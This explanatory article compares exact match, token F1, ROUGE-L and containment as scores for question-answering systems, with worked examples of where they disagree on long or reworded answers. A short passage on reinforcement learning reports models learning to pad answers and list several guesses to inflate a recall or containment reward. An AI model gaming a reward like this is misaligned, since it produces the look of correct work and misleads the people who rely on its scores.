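# Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L in question answering: what each measures and where they disagree on long answers

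## How a written answer is scored against a reference

Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L automatically score a question-answering system's reply by comparing it with an answer that people have already accepted as correct. Exact match is 1 if the two texts are the same after light cleaning, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 depends on how many words the texts share, and ROUGE-L on how many they share in the same order.

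A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that lets researchers measure different systems on the same task. Each question has one or more reference answers, which some papers call gold answers or ground truth. The text a system produces in reply is the model answer, also called the prediction, candidate or hypothesis. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for example, has 107,785 questions based on Wikipedia articles, and researchers run the test portion again for each new system. With so many answers to mark, they use a program that gives each one a numerical score.

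None of the three scores involves checking the facts. The scoring functions in the official SQuAD program, which Hugging Face hosts, compare the words in a model's answer with those in a reference answer. They don't use the question or the passage that contains the answer.

Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, give two examples where a metric disagrees with human judgement. In the first, the question was who comes to pick up a package in a story. The reference answers were "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and the model answered "two men". This is correct, since the two men in the story are drug dealers. Its human rating was 5 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L was 0 because no word matched. In the second, the reference answer was "tip B" and the model answered "tip A", which is wrong. Its human rating was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, but its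 token F1 was 0.66.

### Short answers and long ones

The reference answer to a short-answer question is a name, number, date or brief phrase. In SQuAD, for example, the reference answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A long-form question calls for a paragraph or more and usually asks how or why. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collects about 272,000 of these from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One of them asks how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems, and its reference answer is 327 words long.

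The two kinds of benchmark differ greatly in answer length. Fan and colleagues counted an average of 130.6 words per answer in ELI5, compared with 3.2 in a later version of SQuAD and 2.0 in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

A long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one such as "gravity". For each ELI5 question, Fan and colleagues used the answer with the most votes as the reference, but in 63% of the threads at least one other answer also met their voting standard. The reference answer to a long-form question is therefore one acceptable answer among several, and a model's answer may be just as good while sharing few words with it.

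### Tokens, precision, recall and the F-score

A scoring program first splits the answer and the reference into tokens, which for these measures are normally words. The SQuAD program, for example, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and splits what remains at the spaces. (These are not the tokens that language models process, which are often fragments of words.) The choice of unit affects the score. The multilingual tests in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of how language models fail to recall facts, split Chinese and Japanese into single characters, so F1 in those two languages is not comparable with F1 in the others.

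Precision is the share of the model answer's tokens that match the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model answer matches. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention the answers "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough", which show the difference. If the longer phrase is the reference answer and the shorter one is the model answer, then after cleaning the reference has four tokens (movement, of, monsoon, trough) and the model answer has two, both of which match.

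- Precision = matching tokens / tokens in the model answer = 2/2 = 1
- Recall = matching tokens / tokens in the reference answer = 2/4 = 0.5

Surplus words in the model answer lower precision, and missing words lower recall. An F-score combines the two into one number. The usual version, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, which matters for wordy answers. Suppose the reference answer is a single word and the model's 100-word answer contains that word once. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.01. Their ordinary average would be about 0.5, but F1 is about 0.02.

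F1 is one member of a family. The general formula has a weight, β, that sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 2 the monsoon example falls from 0.67 to 0.56, and as β grows the score approaches recall, here 0.5. Lin's 2004 paper *ROUGE*, which defines ROUGE-L, cites a 1979 work by Van Rijsbergen for the theory behind this measure. In the paper's summarisation tests, β was so large that only recall counted. A ROUGE-L score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which β was used. Even with the same formula, ROUGE-L can differ from token F1 because it counts only matches that appear in the same order in both texts.

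If the cleaning step treats the "A" in the model answer "tip A" as an article and deletes it, only the token "tip" remains. Precision is then 1/1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 2/3. Without that deletion, F1 would be 0.5, which is still high for a wrong answer.

Some F1 scores don't measure word overlap. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, a prompted model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. F1 is then the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Token F1 uses the same formula, but with precision and recall computed from the words that the answer and the reference share.

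### From one answer to a benchmark score

When a question has several reference answers, the program scores the model's answer against each one and keeps the highest score. The figure in a results table is the mean score over all questions. The SQuAD program multiplies this mean by 100.

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, and the first has two reference answers, "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". A model that answers "monsoon trough" has an F1 of 0.67 against the first reference answer and 1 against the second, and the higher score counts. If its best scores on the other two questions are 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the benchmark score is 50. Every question has the same weight in this mean, however long its answer, and the SQuAD program counts a question without a model answer as 0. For exact match, the mean is the percentage of questions on which the model answer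 matched a reference answer. An average F1 of 50 is harder to interpret, because half the answers may match perfectly and the rest not at all, or every answer may have an F1 of 0.5.

Because only the best score counts, an extra reference answer can raise a model's score but never lower it. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of reference answers are therefore not fully comparable. The reference answers can also disagree with each other. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers for each question in SQuAD's development and test sets, then treated the second as a system's answer and scored it against the others. On the test set, these human answers scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, well below the maximum of 100. The mismatches came mostly from phrases that one person included and another left out, as with the monsoon trough, rather than from real disagreement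 about the answer.

Lin also takes the best score over several references but adds a correction so that human and system scores can be compared. A human text drawn from a pool of M references can be scored against only the other M − 1, while a system's text can be scored against all M. The ROUGE software therefore leaves out each reference in turn, finds the system's best score against the remaining ones, and averages the M results.

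### Where the measures come from

Exact match and token F1 became standard with reading tests like SQuAD, in which each answer is a span, a stretch of text copied from a given passage. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted the smallest segment of the passage that answered each one, and the system had to pick out a segment too. Rajpurkar and colleagues say an important benefit of spans is that they are easier to evaluate than free-form answers. Comparing words is a sensible way to mark such a test because a correct answer normally consists of the passage's own words, and most of the remaining doubt is about where it should begin and end. However, Fan and colleagues point out that requiring answers that can be copied from a text rules out most how and why questions.

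ROUGE-L comes from research on summarisation. Lin designed the ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) measures to compare machine-written summaries with human ones, because manual evaluation took so much work. Lin gives an estimate of more than 3,000 hours for even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the yearly summarisation contests. Many of the summaries in those contests were 50 to 400 words long, much closer to a long-form answer than to a three-word span, so it is easy to see why question answering later borrowed the measure. *MS MARCO* (2016), a benchmark built on search-engine users' questions, applied ROUGE-L to its longer textual answers. Fan and colleagues did the same for ELI5. They acknowledged that a question may have many valid answers, but still found the measure useful for ranking related models.

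The division between the two traditions was never strict. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) reports both token F1 and ROUGE-L for a system tested on the version of ELI5 in KILT, a collection of knowledge-heavy benchmarks. Each score is the answer's best overlap with any one of a set of reference answers.

### Long answers to short references

The span tests left little room for long answers. Current models give free-form answers, often in sentences and paragraphs, while many reference answers are still a few words long. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) put 126 short factual questions to 76 models and measured how far each answer ran beyond the shortest sufficient one. The median excess ranged from 8.5 characters for GPT-5 to 1,125.5 for a version of Qwen-Plus with reasoning mode on. Asked for the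 largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also named Jupiter, then added its diameter and other correct facts. Newer models were only slightly wordier than older ones overall, with wide variation between models.

A measure that counts words scores those extra facts as errors. Gemini's first sentence alone, "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter", has eight tokens after SQuAD's cleaning, one of which matches the reference answer. That sentence has an exact match of 0 and a token F1 of 0.22, and the extra facts lower the F1 further.

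Borisov and colleagues gave the models no instruction about length. A benchmark can include a request for brevity, but the score then depends on how the request is worded. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, ran GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations with three answering prompts. Average token F1 was 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9, with the highest score coming from the prompt for terse answers. They attribute the whole difference to verbosity. F1 alone cannot confirm this, since a prompt may also change how many answers are right, but the 34-point difference is larger than many of those that researchers use such scores to detect.

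Token F1 penalizes answers much longer than the reference, even when the reference is itself long. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where models research legal questions, the experts' reference answers average 536 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers average about 2,320. The benchmark marks answers against a list of required points, so this difference in length does not lower the scores. Under token F1, a 2,320-word answer containing every word of a 536-word reference would have a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.23, which limits its score to about 0.38.

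Many benchmarks now use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, or how correct it is. The judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026), for example, receives the question, the reference answer and the model answer, and must reply "yes" or "no". An LLM judge can accept a correct answer that exact match rejects. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the exact match score is lower than the judge's accuracy score because exact match rejects correct answers that contain extra words.

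Researchers differ on how far to trust an LLM judge. *MemRR* (2026), a benchmark for memory across text and images, uses one as its main measure and also reports token F1. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) uses one only as a supporting measure, because its verdicts can change with the model and the wording of the prompt. That paper applies the same simplification step to every system's answers before computing F1, so that differences in style affect the score less.

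## Exact match: is the answer the same string?

For exact match, the SQuAD program cleans the model answer and the reference answer in the same four steps, then checks whether the resulting strings are identical. The table shows how cleaning changes the model answer "The U.S. Senate."

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | The U.S. Senate. |
| Put everything in lowercase | the u.s. senate. |
| Delete punctuation | the us senate |
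| Delete "a", "an" and "the" | us senate |
| Collapse spaces | us senate |

The last step matters because the program puts a space where each article stood, and these spaces would otherwise prevent a match. If the reference answer is "US Senate", it also becomes "us senate", and the model answer scores 1. A match with any one of the reference answers is enough:

EM = 1 if clean(model answer) = clean(r) for at least one reference answer r, and 0 otherwise

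Exact match gives no partial credit. If the only reference answer is "United States Senate", then "The U.S. Senate." scores 0, the same as "the Supreme Court" or an empty reply.

### What the cleaning repairs and what it leaves

The cleaning removes differences in capitals, articles, spacing and most punctuation, so "1,000" matches "1000" and "Gravity." matches "gravity". Most other differences remain, and each row of the next table shows two texts that exact match treats as different. The two forms of Tim Cook's name come from *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021), those of Ambedkar's from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), and the last two rows from *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024).

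| Difference | One text | The other text |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | Timothy Donald Cook | Tim Cook |
| Abbreviation | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | B. R. Ambedkar |
| Number format | 3 | three |
| Unit | 5 km | 5 kilometres |
| Date format | 19 October 1512 | October 19, 1512 |
| More detail | Bergen | Bergen county, New Jersey |
| Less detail | Jan 20, 2021 | 2021 |

A score of 0 is sometimes fair. Li and colleagues adapted quiz competition rules to machine answers. Under those rules, "2021" is wrong if the question asks when Joe Biden became president and the reference answer is the full date, and "Europe" is wrong for the location of the Eiffel Tower if the reference answer is "France". However, "Joseph Biden" is correct if the reference answer is "Joe Biden". Exact match gives all three answers 0 because it has no information about how much detail the question requires.

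The cleaning can also make a wrong answer count as correct. Deleting the decimal point turns "3.5" into "35", so a model that answers "35" when the correct answer is "3.5" scores 1. The blood types "B+" and "B-" both become "b", and "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin". These errors occur only when the wrong and right answers differ by just a symbol or an article, so they are unlikely in questions about people and places and more likely in questions about measurements, codes or formulas.

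Deleting punctuation can also make two answers with the same meaning fail to match. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of "s-block" and "s block", two spellings of a chemistry term. Deleting the hyphen turns the first into "sblock", which doesn't match the second. The program's list of punctuation marks includes the hyphen but not the longer en dash, so "2-6" becomes "26", while the same range written with an en dash stays unchanged.

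### Correctness and form in one score

An answer scores 1 only if it is right and also has the wording and length that the benchmark's makers chose. Rajpurkar and colleagues report a human score of 77.0% on SQuAD's test set, so almost one human answer in four failed to match, mostly because of non-essential words. This could happen with a question in a Stanford course handout on SQuAD, which asks why Tesla was returned to Gospic. The passage says that it was "for not having a residence permit". The reference answer starts at "not", so someone who also highlighted "for" would score 0 against it.

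The 77.0% is therefore a poor measure of how well people read. Miller, Krauth and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) that the crowdworkers didn't know how much detail a typical SQuAD answer includes and got no feedback. The researchers answered SQuAD questions themselves after practising on 500 examples and comparing their answers with the reference answers. They did much better than the crowdworkers and about as well as the best models of the time. Practice may not explain the whole difference, since they were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who knew the benchmark well.

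Models can learn the expected form too. Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on 301 questions. Adding 64 sample questions and answers to a prompt that had contained only the question raised its exact match score from 12.6% to 33.9%. The share of answers that human judges accepted rose much less, from 71.4% to 75.8%. The samples made the answers slightly more accurate, but their main effect was on the form of the answers.

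Exact match can also fall sharply while a model's answers remain about as accurate. In *SanSi* (2026), one of the training methods tested lengthened a language model's answers from an average of 2.6 words to 5.5. Exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6, but the share of answers that a grader accepted as correct hardly changed (37.0% before training and 37.5% after). With a different training method, the model gave answers such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference answer was "Dr. Socrates". The grader accepted 95.6% of the answers that added words to the reference answer in this way.

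### Stricter and looser versions

The strictest version compares the texts without cleaning them. It distinguishes "B+" from "B-" and "3.5" from "35", but it also counts "Gravity." as wrong when the reference answer is "gravity". It suits answers in which every character matters, such as product codes.

Another option is to keep the exact string comparison and add reference answers. Si and colleagues took alternative names from Wikipedia and Freebase, a large database of facts. For Sun Life Stadium, for instance, Freebase supplied Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park and several others. With the longer lists, the same model's exact match score rose from 49.9 to 54.7 on TriviaQA, from 34.9 to 36.4 on Natural Questions (a benchmark of search-engine queries) and from 18.9 to 19.6 on SQuAD. The gain depends on how many answers are names. Si and colleagues found aliases for 88% of TriviaQA's reference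 answers but only 32% of SQuAD's, because many SQuAD answers are ordinary phrases.

Longer lists can cause wrong answers to be accepted, though this seems to be rare. Si and colleagues checked 150 answers whose marking had changed from wrong to right and judged 145 of them correct. They found more errors among the aliases they had added to SQuAD's training questions. One question asks in which French city a torch relay started, and the database listed "France" as an alias for "Paris". Another asks for the nickname of Everton football club, and "Everton F.C." counted as an alias for "the people's club", even though it is the club's name and not its nickname.

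Containment match changes the comparison itself. It gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere inside the model answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the reference answer is "Berlin":

| Model answer | Exact match | Containment match |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Germany is Berlin. | 0 | 1 |
| It is Bonn, not Berlin. | 0 | 1 |
| Bonn, Berlin, Munich or Hamburg | 0 | 1 |
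| Germany's capital is Bonn. | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why containment is useful, and the third and fourth show its drawback. Containment requires every word of the reference answer to appear in the predicted answer, so recall is always 1 when it succeeds, but the predicted answer can also contain any other words.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studies what happens when a user tells a model the right answer after the model has given a wrong one. Mistral-7B often put the user's answer into a longer sentence, sometimes only to reject it. Tran's example of a reply that containment wrongly accepts is "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", where Edward Hopper is the right answer. On 139 questions that Mistral-7B had got wrong twice, by containment it accepted the correction 72% of the time when the user simply stated the answer and 71% of the time when the user presented it as a retrieved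 note. When a language model read the replies in full, the figures were 55% and 25%, so containment missed that simply stating the answer worked about twice as well.

Tran also accepts a model answer that appears inside the reference answer. "Cook" then counts as correct for "Timothy Donald Cook", but so would "20" for "Jan 20, 2021".

Lists of guesses become a problem when the score is used as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When *MaskSearch* (2025) rewarded a model for recall alone, the model learned to add a great deal of irrelevant text. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model then listed several possible answers within the limit.

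*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports similar padding under a reward it calls exact match. Under the definition used here, an answer with one extra word scores 0, so padding can't help. The reward was probably a form of containment, so a paper that reports "exact match" may not be using the test defined here.

Containment also rejects some correct answers. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes a Russian answer that correctly named Brazil and Portugal. Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, so the answer did not contain the dictionary forms used in the reference answers. A date stored as "1997-06-26" also failed to match when the model wrote it in another form.

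These problems matter less when answers are short. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) checked 200 containment verdicts by hand and found no errors. The models had been told to reply briefly, and most replies were a single name, such as "York" or "Birmingham" for Judi Dench's birthplace. Replies this short leave little room for a denial or a list, so containment gives nearly the same result as exact match.

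### When models answer in sentences

A model that puts correct answers into sentences can have an exact match score near zero. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports KILT results for Llama-3-8B, which received retrieved documents but no extra training. Its scores on most tasks were extremely low, often close to zero, because its outputs did not match the reference answers. The exception was ELI5, where KILT uses ROUGE-L.

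The researchers switched to containment for Llama only and kept exact match for the other models. Llama then scored higher than KEDiT on TriviaQA (86.97 to 62.11), Natural Questions (54.53 to 44.50) and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document (43.60 to 28.38). Llama's output had evidently contained the reference answers all along, though some may have appeared only in denials or guesses.

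The paper acknowledges that the change "significantly inflated" Llama's scores. It also says KEDiT still consistently outperforms the other systems, but it doesn't in these three columns. The figures don't show that Llama is better either, because the two models were evaluated differently. Evaluating both models both ways would have shown how much of the gap came from the evaluation method.

Containment doesn't always solve the problem. Tran left out the PopQA dataset because several models had an accuracy of 0 on it, which Tran attributes to the matching and the answer format rather than the models' knowledge.

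### Paragraph-length references

Exact match is close to useless when the reference answer is a paragraph. If a good answer had a 90% chance of using the same word as the reference at each position, which is generous for two people writing independently, it would have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of matching a three-word reference. For a 130-word reference, the average length in ELI5, the chance would be 0.9¹³⁰, or about one in 900,000. Real word choices are not independent of each other, but the conclusion would be the same under any realistic assumption.

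Good and bad models would therefore all score 0, and the score couldn't rank them. A rare 1 would most likely mean that the model had seen the reference answer in training and reproduced it. Adding more reference answers would hardly help, because no list could cover all the valid wordings. Containment fails as well, because the whole reference paragraph would have to appear inside the model answer. It can work if the benchmark lists short facts that a long answer should mention, as ASQA does.

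### Where exact match works well

Exact match is fast and cheap. When Li and colleagues scored 10,000 answers in 2024, exact match took three seconds on an ordinary processor and cost nothing, while GPT-4 as an LLM judge took 140 minutes and cost about $120. The difference grows when scoring is part of training. They estimate that using GPT-4 to choose among three models, each trained for three passes through 10,000 examples, would take 21 hours and cost $1,080. Prices have changed since then, but comparing two strings still costs almost nothing.

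Exact match is also hard to cheat, because padded answers and lists of guesses score 0. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes exact match after cleaning as a typical reward for training search agents, models that look up information before they answer. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) argues for string matching when checking whether an agent's reasoning mentions the right names, because the names are short and have little ambiguity, while an LLM judge would slow down training and might reward text that merely sounds plausible.

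Exact match works best when the question fixes the form of the answer. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) used it to test 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. The models filled in a form, and an answer counted as correct only if every field matched the key. Most fields were numbers or yes-or-no choices. Without the relevant rule in the prompt, the models scored between 51.5% and 92.7%, so the test separated strong models from weak ones.

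Even here, free text caused trouble at first. Models wrote "the entire limb" where the key was "entire_limb", and the program marked the answer wrong. SQuAD's cleaning would not have helped, since deleting the underscore gives "entirelimb". Epstein replaced the free-text fields in eleven questions with lists of options. On nine of these questions, the number of cases in which a model was wrong both with and without the rule in front of it fell from 107 to 16. Better cleaning alone would have recovered only 25 of the 107, because most of the other answers were paraphrases. Some of the improvement may have come from the lists, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

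A score of 1 means only that the answer matches the key, although it is usually hard to dispute. One of Epstein's questions was how long a patient should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The answer in the key, 10 years or until age 21, came from a 2017 review, but the guideline had changed the minimum to 5 years in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while eight gave the outdated rule and scored 1. Epstein corrected the key and rescored the stored answers without rerunning the models.

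## Token F1: how many words are shared?

Token F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares some words with the reference answer without being identical to it. Rajpurkar and colleagues treat both texts as "bags of tokens", which means that the program counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order of the words. The calculation has five steps:

1. Clean both texts as for exact match, and split them into words.
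2. Count the words in the model answer (n) and in the reference answer (m).
3. For each word that occurs in both texts, take the smaller of its two counts. The sum of these is the overlap, c.
4. Calculate precision, c/n, and recall, c/m.
5. Take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If c is 0, the score is 0.

The last two steps simplify to one formula:

F1 = 2c / (n + m)

In the monsoon trough example, c is 2, n is 2 and m is 4, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, while exact match is 0.

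Taking the smaller count limits what a model can gain by repeating itself. *PaperGuide* (2026), which trains small language models to read research papers, gives the example of a nonsensical answer that repeats "in learning high-performance generalist agents" three times. The phrase occurs once in the 14-word reference answer, so only five of the answer's 15 words count as matches. F1 is then 10/29, or about 0.34 (the paper gives 0.357). *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) instead counts each distinct word only once per text. The answer would then count as five words, all of them matches, and its F1 would rise to 0.53.

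### Credit for near misses

An answer that matches exactly always has an F1 of 1, so the gap between average F1 and average exact match comes entirely from the other answers. On SQuAD's test set, humans scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, so the 23% of their answers that failed to match had an average F1 of about 0.43. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested a simple statistical model, which scored 40.4 and 51.0, so its non-matching answers averaged only about 0.18. The gap is about ten points for both, but the humans' non-matching answers overlapped much more with the reference answers.

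This partial credit is useful in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares exact match and token F1 as rewards for small models that look up information. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If no attempt matches exactly, exact match gives all five a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. F1 can still separate attempts that share words with the reference answer from those that share none. *R1-Searcher* (2025) tried exact match, containment match and F1 as rewards for a similar task. F1 produced the best final results and exact match the worst.

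### Shared words are not shared facts

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes F1 as rewarding answers that are "substantially correct" even if their wording differs. That is true only when a correct answer reuses the reference answer's words, and a wrong answer can reuse them too. Exact match gives 0 in every row of this table:

| Reference answer | Model answer | Correct? | Token F1 |
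|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1512 | October 19, 1512 | Yes | 1 |
| doctor | physician | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | three | Yes | 0 |
| Pierre Curie | Marie Curie | No | 0.50 |
| 5 km | 50 km | No | 0.50 |
| not guilty | guilty | No | 0.67 |
| George H. W. Bush | George W. Bush | No | 0.86 |
| Brazil beat Germany | Germany beat Brazil | No | 1 |

Because token F1 ignores word order, it scores the date correctly but gives the wrong football result too much credit. In the other wrong answers, a surname or a unit counts as much as the word that makes the answer right or wrong.

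One wrong word lowers F1 less as the answer gets longer. If a model copies an m-word reference answer but replaces one word with a wrong one, F1 is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.50 for two words and 0.99 for 130. *PaperGuide* gives an example of intermediate length. Changing "generalist agents" to "expert agents" in its reference answer makes the description of a paper false, but the changed answer still scores 0.929. A clumsy but fair paraphrase of the same sentence scores 0.643.

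*DROP* (2019), a reading test with many questions about numbers, partly addresses this problem by setting F1 to 0 whenever the numbers in the two answers don't match, whatever other words they share. A wrong "50 km" therefore gets no credit for the unit. The change doesn't address wrong names or a missing "not".

### The cost of extra words

Suppose a model answer contains every word of an m-word reference answer and k other words. Then F1 = 2m / (2m + k), and the cost of the extra words depends on how long the reference answer is:

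| Extra words | 1-word reference | 5-word reference | 50-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

In their study of agentic memory systems, Chen and colleagues give an example where the reference answer is "Sweden". The model answer "Sweden" scores 1, while "The country is Sweden" scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.40, because all four words count. SQuAD's cleaning would delete the article "The" and raise the score to 0.50, a gain of ten points on a 100-point scale.

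Chen and colleagues use their example to illustrate a problem on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long past conversations. LoCoMo's official scoring would also give the sentence 0.50. *MemRouter* (2026) reports that this scoring removes articles and the word "and", and reduces words to their stems so that "store" matches "stores". The SQuAD program removes only English articles, while the multilingual tests in *On the Tip of the Tongue* use a version that also removes Spanish and Arabic ones.

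The answering prompt has a much larger effect than the cleaning, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini:

| Answering prompt | Average token F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| From the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Prompt for terse answers | 52.9 |

Two of these prompts come from published papers, and switching from one to the other changes F1 by 17 points. For comparison, *Memory in the LLM Era* reports LoCoMo scores from 27.6 to 42.9 for six memory systems in one of its tests, a difference of 15 points. F1 scores from papers that used different prompts are therefore weak evidence of which memory system is better.

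A correct answer in a full sentence can even score lower than a short wrong one. In an example from *Memory in the LLM Era*, the question is when Caroline went to a support group, and the reference answer is "7 May 2023". A sentence with the correct date scores 0.375, while the wrong date alone, "8 May 2023", scores 0.667. These scores count punctuation marks as tokens. SQuAD's cleaning would raise the sentence's score to 0.46, still below that of the wrong date.

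### Is the penalty fair?

If a prompt asks for a brief answer, a lower score for a long one seems reasonable. The penalty also discourages models from listing guesses. *ZeroSearch* switched to an F1 reward because its earlier reward led to padded answers. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025), which trains agents to answer questions from a database of facts, computes an F-score over whole answers instead of words, so that an agent can't score well by returning a large set of mostly wrong candidates. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same idea to longer responses. Its reward combines the share of required points that a response covers with a measure of how much of the response is necessary and factually correct.

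Token F1 penalizes extra words without measuring whether they are true or useful. "Sweden, where she grew up" scores 0.33 against "Sweden" whether she grew up there or in Norway. The penalty is also harder to justify when the prompt didn't ask for a short answer. According to *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical assistants with memory, LoCoMo's official prompts place no explicit limit on the output.

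In training, the penalty can make a correct answer score lower than a wrong one. One reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* gives 0.1 to a reply that has the right format but shares no words with the reference answer. Any reply that shares words with it gets its F1. If the reference answer is one word, a 20-word answer that includes it gets 2/21, or 0.095, slightly less than a wrong answer in the right format.

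A benchmark can also measure length separately. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about UK government services and reported verbosity and factuality as separate results, so readers can decide how much brevity matters.

### Asking for short answers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be brief. *RecMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, says that many LoCoMo evaluations strictly limit answer length, for example to fewer than five words, to increase the overlap. It keeps such limits on LoCoMo to make its results comparable with earlier ones, but drops them on another memory benchmark to avoid penalizing valid longer answers.

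*MedMemoryBench* modifies LoCoMo's prompts to request concise answers, then counts an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.5. If the reference answer is "Sweden", "The country is Sweden" counts as correct only if the cleaning removes "The". "8 May 2023" also counts as correct when the reference answer is "7 May 2023".

Short answers leave less room for useful qualifications, and the test no longer shows how the model answers when users set no limit. Short answers can also fail because of their format. In an example from *RecMem*, the reference answer is "16 March, 2023" and the model writes the date as "2023-03-16". SQuAD's cleaning turns the model's date into the single token "20230316", so F1 is 0 even if the model gives only the date.

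Models don't always keep to the requested length either. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small models for the shortest correct answer to questions about fictional events, using documents supplied with each question. As the number of documents increased, the answers became longer, and both F1 and exact match drifted downwards. F1 alone would have suggested that the extra documents did harm. But when the documents came from different genres, such as news and blogs, an LLM judge accepted more answers as documents were added. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share accepted rose from 72.6% with one document to 87.8% with five.

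### Extracting the answer first

Another remedy is to let the model write freely but score only the part that answers the question. The search agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* put their answers between markers, and a program scores only the last marked block. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a correct answer outside the markers gets no credit. *DeepResearcher* (2025), which also trains search agents with F1, gives a reward of −1 for a wrong format, so a correct answer with a missing marker scores lower than a wrong answer in the right format.

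*Memory in the LLM Era* uses a language model to shorten every system's answers before scoring them. In the example about Caroline, this reduces the sentence to "May 7, 2023" and raises its F1 from 0.375 to 0.857, above the wrong date. The effect on LoCoMo averages differed greatly between systems:

| Memory system | F1 before shortening | F1 after shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 | 42.89 |
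| MemoryOS | 35.72 | 37.36 |
| MemTree | 35.36 | 38.53 |
| Mem0 | 31.40 | 34.55 |
| LightMem | 29.88 | 34.70 |
| A-MEM | 26.90 | 27.62 |

Zep's lead over the next system grew from 0.2 points to 4.4. MemTree overtook MemoryOS, and LightMem narrowly overtook Mem0. The original ranking therefore partly reflected how wordy the systems were. However, the score now depends on a second model, which could drop an important qualification or pick the right answer from a list of guesses. Readers can no longer recompute F1 from the original answers alone.

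### Reporting recall separately

Recall doesn't fall when an answer contains extra words, so it can show whether a low F1 comes from missing words or surplus ones. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) argued for using recall. On Natural Questions, a version of Llama-2 had an F1 of 9.8, compared with 53.9 for FiD, an older type of model trained on that benchmark's own answers. But Llama-2 had higher recall, at 59.3 compared with FiD's 54.5. People also checked 1,200 answers from four chat and instruction-following models on three benchmarks. They judged 448 correct even though F1 was 0.3 or lower, and in 61% of those cases the answer was more elaborate than the reference.

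Ross and colleagues also report recall, which closely followed the LLM judge's verdicts while F1 gradually fell. Some of this agreement came from their instructions, which told the judge, when in doubt, to accept any answer that contained the reference answer. Their result shows that the longer answers still contained the right words, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of their content was acceptable.

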